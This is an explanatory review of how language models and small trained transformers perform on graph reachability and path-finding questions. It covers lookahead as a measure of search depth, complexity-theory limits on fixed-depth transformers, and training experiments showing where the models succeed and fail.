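# How language models perform on graph connectivity and path questions as chains grow longer

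## What path questions ask and how their difficulty is measured

A path question asks whether a series of links leads from one item to another, and often which links they are. Drivers ask path questions about roads, genealogists about descent, and programmers about chains of function calls. A language model usually gets the links in the prompt, as a list of pairs or in ordinary sentences, and has to join them up. Researchers like to test reasoning with these questions because a short program can generate any number of them, compute the correct answers, and make the chain of links as long as needed.

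Path questions use terms from graph theory. The textbook chapter *Basic Graph Algorithms* defines a graph as a set of things together with a set of pairs of those things. The things are called nodes and the pairs are called edges. A directed edge runs one way, like a citation from one paper to another, while an undirected edge runs both ways, like most roads. A step along one edge is a hop. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. Its length is the number of edges, so a path through four nodes is three hops long. A node is reachable from another if there is a path to it from that node. In an undirected graph, nodes that can all reach one another form a component, and no path connects one component to another.

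### Four forms of question

The simplest path question, called reachability or connectivity, is whether any path exists from a start node to a target node. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) asks this as a true/false question about two nodes of an undirected graph. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) asks it about scientific papers and lets the model follow citations in either direction. It also includes a multiple-choice version in which exactly one of several candidate papers is reachable.

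Path-finding questions require the model to name the nodes of a path, or at least the next node on it, and some studies accept only the shortest path. Demaine, Ku and Solomon point out in *Lecture 9* of their MIT algorithms course that any method for finding shortest paths also settles reachability, so the shortest-path problem is at least as hard. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) asks only for the first node after the start. Its graphs are stars, in which several arms of equal length run out from the start node and the target sits at the end of one of them. Choosing the right arm determines the rest of the path, and because the arms look alike, the model can't tell which one is right from the nodes near the start.

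In a counting question, the model must give the number of nodes reachable from the start. The search has to be exhaustive because there is no target node at which it can stop early, and missing a single node makes the count wrong. A reachability question whose answer is "no" also requires an exhaustive search, though this is less obvious. A search forward from the start can rule out a path only after visiting every node the start can reach.

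In relational chaining, the edges have labels. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) uses short stories about families to test whether a model can work out how two characters are related when the story does not say so directly. If Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, then Jim is Bob's grandfather. The model must find the chain from Jim through Alice to Bob, know that a mother's father is a grandfather, and apply another rule of that kind for each further link. The answer is one of a fixed list of relations, and the length of a chain is the number of facts in it.

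### A small graph worked by hand

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to introduce its Deep Reasoning Dataset, a collection of generated path problems. The example graph has six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, and five directed edges: (2,3), (4,1), (3,6), (5,4) and (5,3). The pair (2,3) means that an edge runs from 2 to 3 but not from 3 to 2. The start is node 5 and the target is node 6.

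The standard method for such a question is breadth-first search (BFS). It visits every node one hop from the start, then every node two hops away, and so on, and never visits the same node twice. In round 1 the search follows the two edges leaving node 5 and reaches nodes 4 and 3, neither of which is the target. In round 2 it follows the edge from 4 to 1 and the edge from 3 to 6. Node 6 is the target, so the search stops. The path is 5→3→6, two hops long.

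In the same graph, the four nodes reachable from node 5 are 3, 4, 1 and 6. Node 2 is not reachable because no edge runs into it. A search for it would go on to a third round, find nothing new and end with the answer no. If the edges were undirected, node 2 would be reachable through node 3.

Breadth-first search (BFS) takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges, as Demaine and colleagues show. An ordinary program can therefore easily search a graph of several thousand nodes, so if a language model fails on one, it cannot be because the problem is intractable.

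The same five edges can also represent a logical argument. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) give these rules about Alice: if she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded; if she is a mammal, she has fur; if she has fur, she sheds; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver; if she is a bird, she is warm-blooded. Given that Alice is a mammal, the task is to prove that she can shiver. If 5 stands for "mammal", 3 for "warm-blooded", 4 for "has fur", 1 for "sheds", 6 for "can shiver" and 2 for "bird", the rules become the five edges above, and the proof is the path 5→3→6. It also follows that Alice has fur, but that leads only to the conclusion that she sheds.

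A rule "if A then B" is an edge from A to B, and proving a goal from a given fact means finding a path from the fact to the goal. This works only for rules with one condition, because no single edge can express "if A and B, then C". Path-finding therefore amounts to proof search in a very small logic. Almost every richer logic contains this one, so Saparov and colleagues treat the task as a minimum that any general reasoner has to master.

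### Path length and lookahead

Many studies measure difficulty by path length. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests whether a model can move from a start concept to a target concept by choosing among links. It sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard by the length of the shortest path.

It can mislead badly, however. Consider a chain graph, a single line of nodes. Only one edge leaves the start, so a model that has to name the next node needs no search whatever, whether the target lies three hops away or three thousand. It can copy the only candidate. This is a small instance of a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on typical examples without following the path. (If the question is about the whole path, a long chain still means many steps to write out, but none of them involves a choice.)

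Saparov and colleagues therefore measure lookahead, the number of BFS rounds that a searcher needs before the correct first step can be told from the wrong ones. Let P be the path from start to target, and let the S_i be the paths that leave the start and share no other node with P. With |P| for the length of P in edges, the lookahead is

L = min{|P|, max_i |S_i|}.

The formula takes the minimum because the search can end either by reaching the target or by first exhausting every wrong branch, which leaves only the correct one. In the worked example, P is 5→3→6 and the only S is 5→4→1. Both are two edges long, so the lookahead is 2. If a long line of nodes were added after node 6 and the target moved to its end, 100 hops from the start, the lookahead would still be 2, because the wrong branch would still be two edges long.

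Rameshkumar and colleagues compute lookahead with a modified BFS that does not quite match the formula. It records which first steps lead to each node, and stops when it reaches the target or when all the nodes in the current round share a first step. It needs one extra round to detect that a branch has ended, so it returns 3 for the lengthened example. On a chain, the formula has no S_i to take a maximum over, but the procedure stops in its first round, which gives the usual lookahead of 1 for chains. The discrepancy disappears when some wrong branch is at least as long as the right path, and both groups deliberately generate their harder graphs that way.

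Lookahead also measures difficulty only for forward search. In the worked graph, the only edge into the target, node 6, comes from node 3, which is a neighbour of the start. A backward search from the target therefore finds the right first step after one hop. Tran and Saparov guard against this by attaching false trails, each as long as the true path, to both the start and the target.

### Measures of size

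Besides lookahead, studies vary the number of branches B, which is the number of edges leaving the start node and so the number of possible first steps. They also vary the number of nodes, the number of edges and the prompt length. Comparing the worked example with two larger graphs shows that these are different quantities.

| | Worked example | Chain of 101 nodes | Star with 5 arms of 20 nodes |
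|---|---|---|---|
| Path length in hops | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| Lookahead | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Branches | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Nodes | 6 | 101 | 101 |
| Edges | 5 | 100 | 100 |

The chain and the star have the same numbers of nodes and edges, so prompts that list their edges are about equally long. The chain has a much longer path, but only the star requires a search.

In practice, the measures tend to rise together. A star with B arms of length L has 1 + B·L nodes, and the generator of Rameshkumar and colleagues needs at least that many, so 16 branches at a lookahead of 100 require at least 1,601 nodes. *XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic puzzles for comparing a model's skills across languages, places a shortest path of d hops among n parallel chains, each c hops longer than the path. The graph then has (d + 1) + n(d + c − 1) nodes and, before any extra cross-links, d + n(d + c) edges. With three chains,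 each one hop longer than the path, the graph has 17 nodes and 19 edges for a four-hop path, and 33 nodes and 35 edges for an eight-hop path. If accuracy falls between those two settings, the cause may be the longer path, the larger graph, or the longer prompt.

Tran and Saparov separate path length from component size and prompt length. They set the number of papers in a component independently of the path, and pad the prompt with unrelated text to a set length. Their "question depth" counts the nodes on the path, including both ends, so a depth of 32 is a path of 31 hops.

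Node count alone is a poor guide to path length. Wang and colleagues grade the difficulty of their connectivity problems mainly by the number of nodes, and they join pairs of nodes at random with a set probability. In a random graph of N nodes with edge probability p, the average path is about (ln N − γ)/ln(pN) + 1/2 hops long, where γ is roughly 0.577. With 26 nodes and a probability of 0.3, that is 1.8 hops. Adding nodes at the same probability makes the average path slightly shorter.

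### Where a language model does its searching

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Large models are generally transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer is a stack of layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer revises in two stages. Attention moves information from one token to another, while the feedforward part works on one token at a time (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2025). A model can combine the edges (5,3) and (3,6) into a path only if attention brings them together in some layer.

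A forward pass runs the input through all the model's layers once and produces one new token. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass has the same number of successive stages whether the path has two hops or two hundred. Combining several steps inside the forward pass, with no text in between, is called latent reasoning.

In written reasoning, or chain of thought, a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer and can read them back, and each token brings another forward pass. For a path question, it might write out BFS round by round, so that round 2 starts from text already in view. How much this reduces the work within each forward pass depends on what the model writes. If it writes only the path, node by node, picking the first node correctly can still require the whole search within a single forward pass, as Saparov and colleagues observe; lookahead measures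 how deep that search must go. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model when a program finds its final answer correct.

### Chance level and scoring

Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. For yes/no questions, it is 50% when half the answers are yes. Wang and colleagues discarded surplus questions to keep that balance. A model that always answers "no" also scores 50% on a balanced set, getting every unreachable pair right and every reachable pair wrong, so separate scores for the two groups are more informative than the average. When the task is to name the first node on the path, a random guess among B branches is correct with probability 1/B, which is 50% for two branches and about 6% for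 sixteen. An accuracy that levels off near 50% on graphs with two branches is therefore not evidence of search, however long the paths are.

Scoring full paths is stricter than scoring yes-or-no answers. Rameshkumar and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it gives a valid path from start to target, so one invented or missing edge makes it wrong, and a blind guess at a long path will almost never succeed. Even if a model gets each hop right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it will produce a correct 100-hop path only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). The target is always reachable in their path problems, so a model asked only whether a path exists could answer "yes" every time and be right.

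Some schemes give partial credit. For shortest-path questions, Wang and colleagues give full credit for the shortest path and 1/r for the r-th shortest. Scores from different schemes are not directly comparable. On long paths, getting 40% of full paths correct can involve much more searching than getting 60% on balanced yes/no questions.

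## What theory says a single forward pass can compute

A transformer can follow a path for far more than one hop per layer, so a model with 40 layers isn't limited to about 40 hops. But there are strong reasons to think that any fixed number of layers still imposes some limit. Those reasons concern the best possible weights, which training may not find, and several of the disagreements between theory and experiment depend on whether it does.

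### The circuit argument

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth, meaning the same depth for inputs of every length, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits can use AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a set value.

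A transformer's attention layers compute weighted averages. Threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in constant depth, so they can simulate a fixed number of layers with a fixed number of circuit levels. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) collects the formal results. A TC0 circuit can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

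Two further classes come in because of memory. L contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to hold a few node names but not a list of visited nodes. NL is the same, except that the machine may guess, and it answers yes if some series of guesses succeeds. Directed reachability clearly belongs to NL: begin at the start node, guess the next node each time, and remember only the current one. It is also complete for NL, which means that a very simple translation turns any problem in NL into a directed reachability question. Undirected reachability lies in L and is complete for L. (Lying in L would not make it hard by itself. The completeness does that.)

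If a fixed-depth transformer solved directed reachability on graphs of every size, that problem would be in TC0, and so would everything else in NL. L would then equal NL, since TC0 lies inside L. Similarly, if a fixed-depth transformer solved undirected reachability, L would equal TC0.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| TC0 circuits can simulate fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision | Proved |
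| TC0 lies inside L, and L lies inside NL | Proved |
| Directed reachability is complete for NL | Proved |
| Undirected reachability is in L and complete for L | Proved |
| NL is larger than L | Conjectured |
| L is larger than TC0 | Conjectured |

Complexity theorists widely believe both conjectures, but Altabaa and colleagues still treat them as open in October 2026. No conjecture is needed for transformers in which every attention head reads exactly one position instead of averaging over several. Circuits without threshold gates, which form the class AC0, can simulate these transformers but provably cannot solve either kind of reachability. Attention in real language models does average over positions, so this theorem does not settle the question for them.

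The argument also doesn't establish the graph size at which failure begins. It implies that a given transformer must give a wrong answer for some graph, but that graph could have ten nodes or ten billion.

### Doubling the distance

In an eight-hop chain graph with nodes numbered 0 to 8, each node starts with a pointer to the next node, except node 8, which points to itself. In one step, every node looks up the node it points to and copies that node's pointer. All the nodes do this at once, and attention is good at this kind of parallel lookup.

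| | Node 0 points to | Node 2 points to | Node 4 points to | Node 6 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| After step 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| After step 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| After step 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Three steps cover eight hops, four would cover 16, and ten would cover 1,024. The method saves steps by doing work that may not be needed. For example, it finds the node four hops beyond node 4 before establishing that node 4 is on the path in question. It also requires every position to be able to read every other position directly. A network that passed messages only along the graph's edges would need eight steps to cover eight hops.

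Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that transformers can do this on a task called k-hop induction, or k-hop lookup. The input is a string of symbols. One hop goes from the current symbol to its most recent earlier occurrence, and then to the symbol just after that. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last symbol is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The most recent "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". Each position leads to at most one other, so the task amounts to following a chain in a graph. A transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, one attention head per layer and constant width can compute k hops, so five layers are enough for eight hops and six for 16.

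In a general graph, a node may lead to several others, so a single pointer is no longer enough. Sanford and colleagues handle this case with Massively Parallel Computation (MPC), a model of distributed computing in which many machines each hold a small share of the input. In every round, each machine can run any computation on its own share and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. A transformer can imitate such a procedure with about one layer per round, so known MPC methods yield a transformer that finds the components of a graph with a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest diameter of any component. Even a very large graph therefore needs few layers if all its nodes are within four hops of each other.

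They also argue that if the one-versus-two-cycles conjecture is true, depth has to grow with log D unless the model is very wide. The conjecture is that machines with small memories need on the order of log N rounds to tell a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes each.

### Counting the layers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give a construction with explicit layer counts, for directed as well as undirected graphs. Let B_ℓ(i, j) stand for "there is a path of at most 2^ℓ hops from i to j", and let C_ℓ(i, k, j) stand for "there is such a path through k, with at most 2^(ℓ−1) hops on each side of k". Then:

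- B_0(i, j) holds if i = j or there is an edge from i to j.
- C_(ℓ+1)(i, k, j) holds if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) both hold.
- B_(ℓ+1)(i, j) holds if C_(ℓ+1)(i, k, j) holds for at least one k.

On the eight-hop chain, B_3(0, 8) holds because C_3(0, 4, 8) does, which in turn depends on the two four-hop halves. One layer computes all the C values and the next computes all the B values, so each doubling takes two layers. With 17 layers of preparation and one to read off the answer, a graph of n nodes takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. With some slack for rounding, a transformer with d layers can therefore solve connectivity on any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes, which is 1,024 nodes for 40 layers. Without the slack, Merrill and Sabharwal get 128 nodes for 32 layers, a common depth for small language models, and 2.1 billion for 80.

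The construction needs little depth but a very long input. It takes the graph as a full table of n² entries and needs n³ blank padding tokens to hold the C values, or about 1.07 billion at 1,024 nodes. Some of its attention heads must read both earlier and later positions, which standard language models do not allow.

A more recent result concerns depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, let a model write out such a search one move at a time and ask how far ahead it can check before each move. With k layers, for k of at least 3, it can test whether the target lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) hops. Six layers reach nine hops and ten layers reach 129. (A related result on small trained models puts the reach of L layers at 3^L.)

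### From construction to training

Each of these results proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights by hand so that the token for (i, k, j) reads exactly the tokens for (i, k) and (k, j). Training starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error on examples. It may settle on a shortcut that fits those examples, or make no progress.

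Ma and Sojoudi's construction covers any number of layers, but their proof that training succeeds covers only the two-layer model, which has no lookahead beyond the next node. For that proof, they set the first layer by hand, start the second from specially chosen weights, and train on a single graph shape with its node labels shuffled in every possible way. Under those conditions, the model learns depth-first search and generalizes to graphs it has never seen.

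In other experiments, trained transformers did about as well as the theory allows. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 symbols and a mixture of hop counts from 0 to 16. Six layers were enough for all the hop counts, five for up to eight hops, and four for up to four, which matches the formula of ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k hops. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate lookups in the proof. The training conditions were unusually favorable, since the models were given the correct answer at every position of the string and saw easy hop counts alongside hard ones.

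Merrill and Sabharwal ran a similar test on sequences of permutations, in which the model must track the combined effect of all the permutations so far. This is as sequential as a graph task, though it involves no graph. Adding about 4.8 layers doubled the sequence length that models could handle at 95% accuracy, while doubling the width added only about seven permutations to that length.

### Width in place of depth

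A transformer's width is the number of values it stores for each token. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) shows that two layers can tell one cycle from two if the width grows in proportion to the number of nodes. A graph made of cycles has only as many edges as nodes, so attention can gather all the edges into a single token, and the feedforward part can solve the problem there.

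A dense graph can have about n² edges, which is too many to fit, so the paper sketches a method that compresses each node's edges with a random projection. This method succeeds with high probability at a width only slightly more than proportional to n. The lower bound from the one-versus-two-cycles conjecture is therefore fragile, because it applies at widths a little below n but not at n.

Merrill and Sabharwal, by contrast, prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even if its width grows as any polynomial in the input length. This is compatible with the result of Yehudai and colleagues because the two proofs assume different feedforward parts. In an ordinary transformer, the feedforward part is a network with one hidden layer. Yehudai and colleagues let it compute any function, so their construction uses fewer attention layers by doing the search in a feedforward part that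 real models do not have.

They also trained models of about 100,000 parameters, from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40, to decide whether graphs of 50 or 100 nodes were connected. Accuracy was about the same for all the shapes, and the shallow ones ran faster. Since one layer did about as well as ten, the task may not have required chaining many edges, so the result is weak evidence about long paths.

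### How much information can cross the prompt

Besides depth, another possible bottleneck is that in most language models a token can read earlier tokens but not later ones. The model therefore has to process the first half of a prompt without any knowledge of the second. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) around this constraint.

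The BAPO model splits a prompt in two at an arbitrary point. The later part must produce the answer from its own tokens, a summary of a bits that the earlier part computes without access to the later part, and at most b tokens fetched from the earlier part. A problem is BAPO-easy if some constants a and b are enough for prompts of every length and every split, and BAPO-hard otherwise. Looking up one item in a list is BAPO-easy because it requires fetching only one token.

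Reachability is hard when the earlier part lists edges that form many separate pieces of path and the later part holds the remaining edges and the question. Which pieces matter depends on the later edges, so a summary written before seeing them has to cover all the possibilities. Fetching tokens does not help much, because the model selects each earlier token independently and cannot look up the edge that continues the one it just fetched. For a graph of m edges, Schnabel and colleagues prove that a summary growing more slowly than m^(1/3) log m bits, together with a number of fetched tokens growing more slowly than m^(1/3), is not enough. They suspect that the true requirement is higher.

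This proof doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it applies only to BAPOs. No theorem connects BAPOs to transformers, whose many positions can together carry a great deal of information across the cut. The claim that trained language models have a small, constant *effective* bandwidth is a hypothesis that has to be tested by experiment. Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without written reasoning. On the BAPO-hard problems, none beat random guessing at inputs of length 200, while most did well on the easy problems at every length. The models also had trouble with a programming version of reachability, in which they had to find the value of the last variable given two parallel chains of variable assignments.

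### Seven theories against the same tasks

By 2026 several such theories existed, and they disagreed. Altabaa and colleagues, two of whom had helped devise BAPO, applied seven of them to a common set of tasks and then ran the tasks. The theories' predictions for reachability, in either direction setting, and for k-hop lookup with a fixed k were as follows.

| Theory | What it models | Reachability | k-hop lookup |
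|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention that reads exactly one earlier position | Hard | Easy |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits without threshold gates | Hard | Easy |
| TC0 | Constant-depth circuits with threshold gates | Hard, if conjectures hold | Easy |
| C-RASP | Programs that can only count earlier positions with some property | Hard, if conjectures hold | Hard |
| MPC | Machines exchanging messages for a fixed number of rounds | Hard, if conjectures hold | Easy |
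| BAPO | Limited information from earlier to later tokens | Hard | Easy |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one input bit changes the answer | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The first experiment trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on up to 65,536 examples and tested them on new inputs of the same size. The second trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. The third tested five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on sizes up to 128 with reasoning switched off. In the graph tasks, an input of size n has n nodes and n randomly placed edges. These tasks had equal numbers of yes and no answers but did not control path length.

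A task passed if its score at the largest size reached 90 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For yes/no questions, that means 95% correct. The grading was generous because one good training run or pretrained model was enough to pass.

The small transformers could not learn reachability even on graphs of eight nodes, whether directed or undirected, and no pretrained model passed the reachability test with reasoning off. On k-hop lookup, the small transformers learned one hop at every size, but they learned two hops only on strings of eight symbols and never learned three. They had four layers, although the construction of Sanford and colleagues needs only three for either two or three hops. The pretrained models failed at one, two and three hops.

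Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning at medium effort. It solved most of the tasks through n = 128, including both kinds of reachability and all three hop counts, but not bracket matching, binary addition or one of the list-lookup tasks. Since the model and the prompts were the same, the difference comes from what it could write before answering. This fits the seven theories, which all concern a single forward pass.

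Across all the tasks, predictions that a task was hard were more reliable than predictions that it was easy. TC0 puts 17 of the 19 tasks within reach, and the small transformers learned eight of those. They failed at both of the tasks it rules out, which are the reachability tasks. Altabaa and colleagues give two reasons why the "easy" predictions did poorly. Some rest on handmade constructions, which training may never find. Others, including those from TC0, rest on an upper limit, and being below the limit only means that a task has not been ruled out. A "hard" prediction, by contrast, is correct whatever causes the failure. Failure was also common. With reasoning off, the pretrained models failed 15 of the 17 tasks they attempted, so calling every task hard would have given more correct predictions than any of the seven theories, the best of which got 12 right.

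There is good reason to doubt that the small transformers failed at reachability for the reason the theories give. The theories' arguments concern graphs that grow without limit, so they cannot explain a failure at eight nodes. The models also failed a much simpler task, deciding whether a given edge appeared in the list. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and marked every edge as a match or not during training, the models learned this task at every size but one, where the best run just missed the threshold. The architecture could therefore do the lookup, but the models had not learned it from training on the final answer alone. A model that has not learned to find one edge will fail at reachability, however many hops its layers could in principle cover.

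## Small transformers trained from scratch to search graphs

Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on at most 65,536 examples each, so a lack of data could explain why the models never learned reachability. Other experiments can rule this out by using a program to generate new search problems throughout training, so that no example has to be repeated. If a model still fails, the cause must be the architecture, the training procedure, or the kind of graphs generated, and the kind of graphs matters a great deal.

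Saparov and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this type. Their models read a list of directed edges, a start node and a target node, and must name the next node on a path to the target. The graphs have no cycles, and the target is always reachable. The main model is a small variant of GPT-2 with six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16. Its input is 128 tokens long, enough for a graph of 41 nodes. Because the edges come in random order, each token can attend to every other token, including later ones. The team trained the model on 883 million freshly generated examples and removed any that matched a test example. Because these conditions are so favorable, the results estimate an upper bound on how well transformers can learn to search.

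### Why random graphs teach little search

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs. The simplest, which they call the naive distribution, orders the nodes and gives each one up to four parents, most often one, from the nodes before it. It then shuffles the labels and picks a start and a target at random. It can produce any acyclic graph with at most four incoming edges per node, so in principle it covers both shallow and deep searches.

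In practice it hardly ever produces a problem with a large lookahead. Most of its problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and in graphs of 41 nodes a lookahead above 6 is, in their words, "astronomically unlikely". A lookahead of 10 requires both a right path and a wrong branch of at least ten hops, and the wrong branch may end or run into the right path at any hop. The chances of avoiding this at each hop multiply, so each further step of lookahead is much rarer than the one before.

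The star distribution produces graphs with a random number of equal arms, as in the path-star task. The balanced distribution first picks a lookahead L, then lays down a path of L hops from start to target and adds wrong branches of L or L + 1 hops. With 41 nodes, L can be as high as 20, because two 20-hop branches and the start node use up the whole graph. A model could still exploit regularities in such a graph, for instance that the start is the only node without an incoming edge. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, if there is room, and scatters further nodes with up to three parents and three children each. The training examples cover the lookaheads evenly.

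The same architecture performed very differently depending on which of the three distributions it was trained on. After training on naive graphs, it had low accuracy on deeper problems, even at lookaheads such as 5 that occurred in its training data. After training on stars, it did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. After training on balanced graphs, it was nearly perfect on all three.

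Six layers are therefore enough for these graphs, and training can find suitable weights. Someone who had tried only the naive distribution would have concluded the opposite, and the 883 million examples would have made that conclusion look safe. Even with unlimited data, training can include too few of the examples that matter.

Another model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12, also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not larger ones. Determining whether this is a limit of the architecture requires knowing what the network is doing.

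### The algorithm inside the network

Saparov and colleagues propose that the trained models use an algorithm they call path-merging. In this algorithm, each node's token stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, attention finds a node at the edge of the set and copies in that node's own set. If node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, then the layer adds node 5 to node 1's set. Path-merging is pointer doubling with sets in place of single pointers, so it can handle graphs that branch.

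To test the proposal, they reconstructed the computation separately for each input:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded all its attention weights, which measure how strongly one token reads another.
2. In the last layer, they changed each weight that feeds the answer, setting it to zero or to the largest value in its row. If the model's score for its original answer dropped by more than a set amount, they marked the weight as important.
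3. They did the same in the earlier layers, and also marked weights that affected the important ones in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they worked out what information it depended on. They swapped a node's label for an unused one, or blanked out a position, and checked whether the match between the two tokens changed.
5. They assembled the pieces from the first layer upward, accepting a copying step only if earlier steps could have delivered the information it relied on.

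An input counts as explained if every node on the correct path has an unbroken series of merges from its own token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer. Path-merging explained almost all of the 2,000 inputs for the trained models, and the method did not find path-merging in a network with random weights.

The copying pattern in the model trained on lookaheads up to 20 also fits this account. Nodes on the path copied mainly from the node one hop before them in the first two layers, from two hops before in the third, and from four hops before in the fourth. If each copy includes the whole stored set, the sets extend back one, two, four and then eight hops. This model searched backward from the target. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 had no such clear pattern, and some of its layers seemed to work forward.

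The untrained control shows that the method does not find path-merging in every network. It is weaker evidence that the trained network uses only path-merging, because the analysis discards any operation that is neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or target. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may also use other heuristics.

The reconstruction also explains the cutoff at lookahead 14. Doubling over six layers could in theory cover 64 hops, but many of the merges in the trained networks did not combine the largest sets available at that layer. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 has more layers than it needs and gains nothing from larger merges, so it learned a version of the algorithm that reaches little farther than its training examples. The cutoff therefore reflects the training data more than the architecture.

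### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer models at each maximum graph size, each from different random starting weights and on 236 million examples. They counted a model as having learned the task if it reached 99.5% accuracy in training. The share of models that did so fell to almost zero as the graphs became larger.

They then kept the graphs at up to 31 nodes and enlarged the models. Larger models reached a plateau sooner, but their error there was still high. The amount of training they then needed to leave the plateau and solve the task had no visible relation to their size. The same was true of models built more like current language models, in which each token can draw information only from earlier tokens and rotary embedding encodes the tokens' positions. Rewriting the edges as sentences ("If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a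 vumpus") made no real difference either.

One experiment tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps. The model saw the graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and had to name the next node to visit. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but the models still had more difficulty with larger graphs. On 35-node graphs, larger models learned from fewer examples but used far more computation in total.

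A second experiment used selection-inference, which splits each search step in two: the model selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names such a child. Four-layer models again had more trouble with larger graphs, and at 45 nodes larger models did no better. The models were good at selecting a node, but on large graphs they were poor at naming an unvisited child of it.

This failure is surprising because naming a child requires no lookahead. The model only has to find an edge that leaves the given node and check that the node at the other end is not on the visited list. Path length therefore cannot fully explain the trouble with large graphs. At least part of the difficulty is picking out the right edge from a long list, which is also where the small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues got stuck.

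Ma and Sojoudi had more success with depth-first search. Their model has two layers. The first layer, which is set by hand, puts both ends of every edge into a single token. In the second layer, one attention head promotes the children of the current node and cancels those already visited. A weaker head points back to the node from which the search arrived, so the model backs up only when no unvisited child is left. They tested the model on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs of 16 nodes, and with enough training it chose a correct move in all of them. When the current node also had an edge back to the node before it, the model needed about 500 times as much training to choose correctly as it did in the other states.

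The hand-set layer keeps track of the edges, so this model never had to learn the step that Saparov and colleagues' models failed at. But the result suggests that a model can learn the rest of depth-first search once that step is in place.

The order of training may matter too. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small model on trees one level deep until it succeeds, then on trees two levels deep. After the first stage, the model usually fails to backtrack from an inner node after trying all its children. The second stage freezes most of the weights and trains the rest to do this.

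### The reach of L layers and the degree shortcut

The naive distribution contained too few deep searches. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random graphs can also have the opposite problem, with too many pairs of nodes out of the model's reach. The models in the paper receive an undirected graph as a table, with one token per node that lists the node's neighbors. They predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes, and a graph counts as correct only if every pair is right.

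In one experiment, researchers trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. Their score fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques, which are groups whose nodes are all joined to one another. Neither adding layers nor searching extensively over training settings helped.

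Every connected pair in a clique is one hop apart, so path length cannot explain the failure on cliques. To find the cause, Ye and colleagues analyze a simplified network called the Disentangled Transformer. It has attention layers but no feedforward layers, and each layer appends its output to the existing representation instead of adding it.

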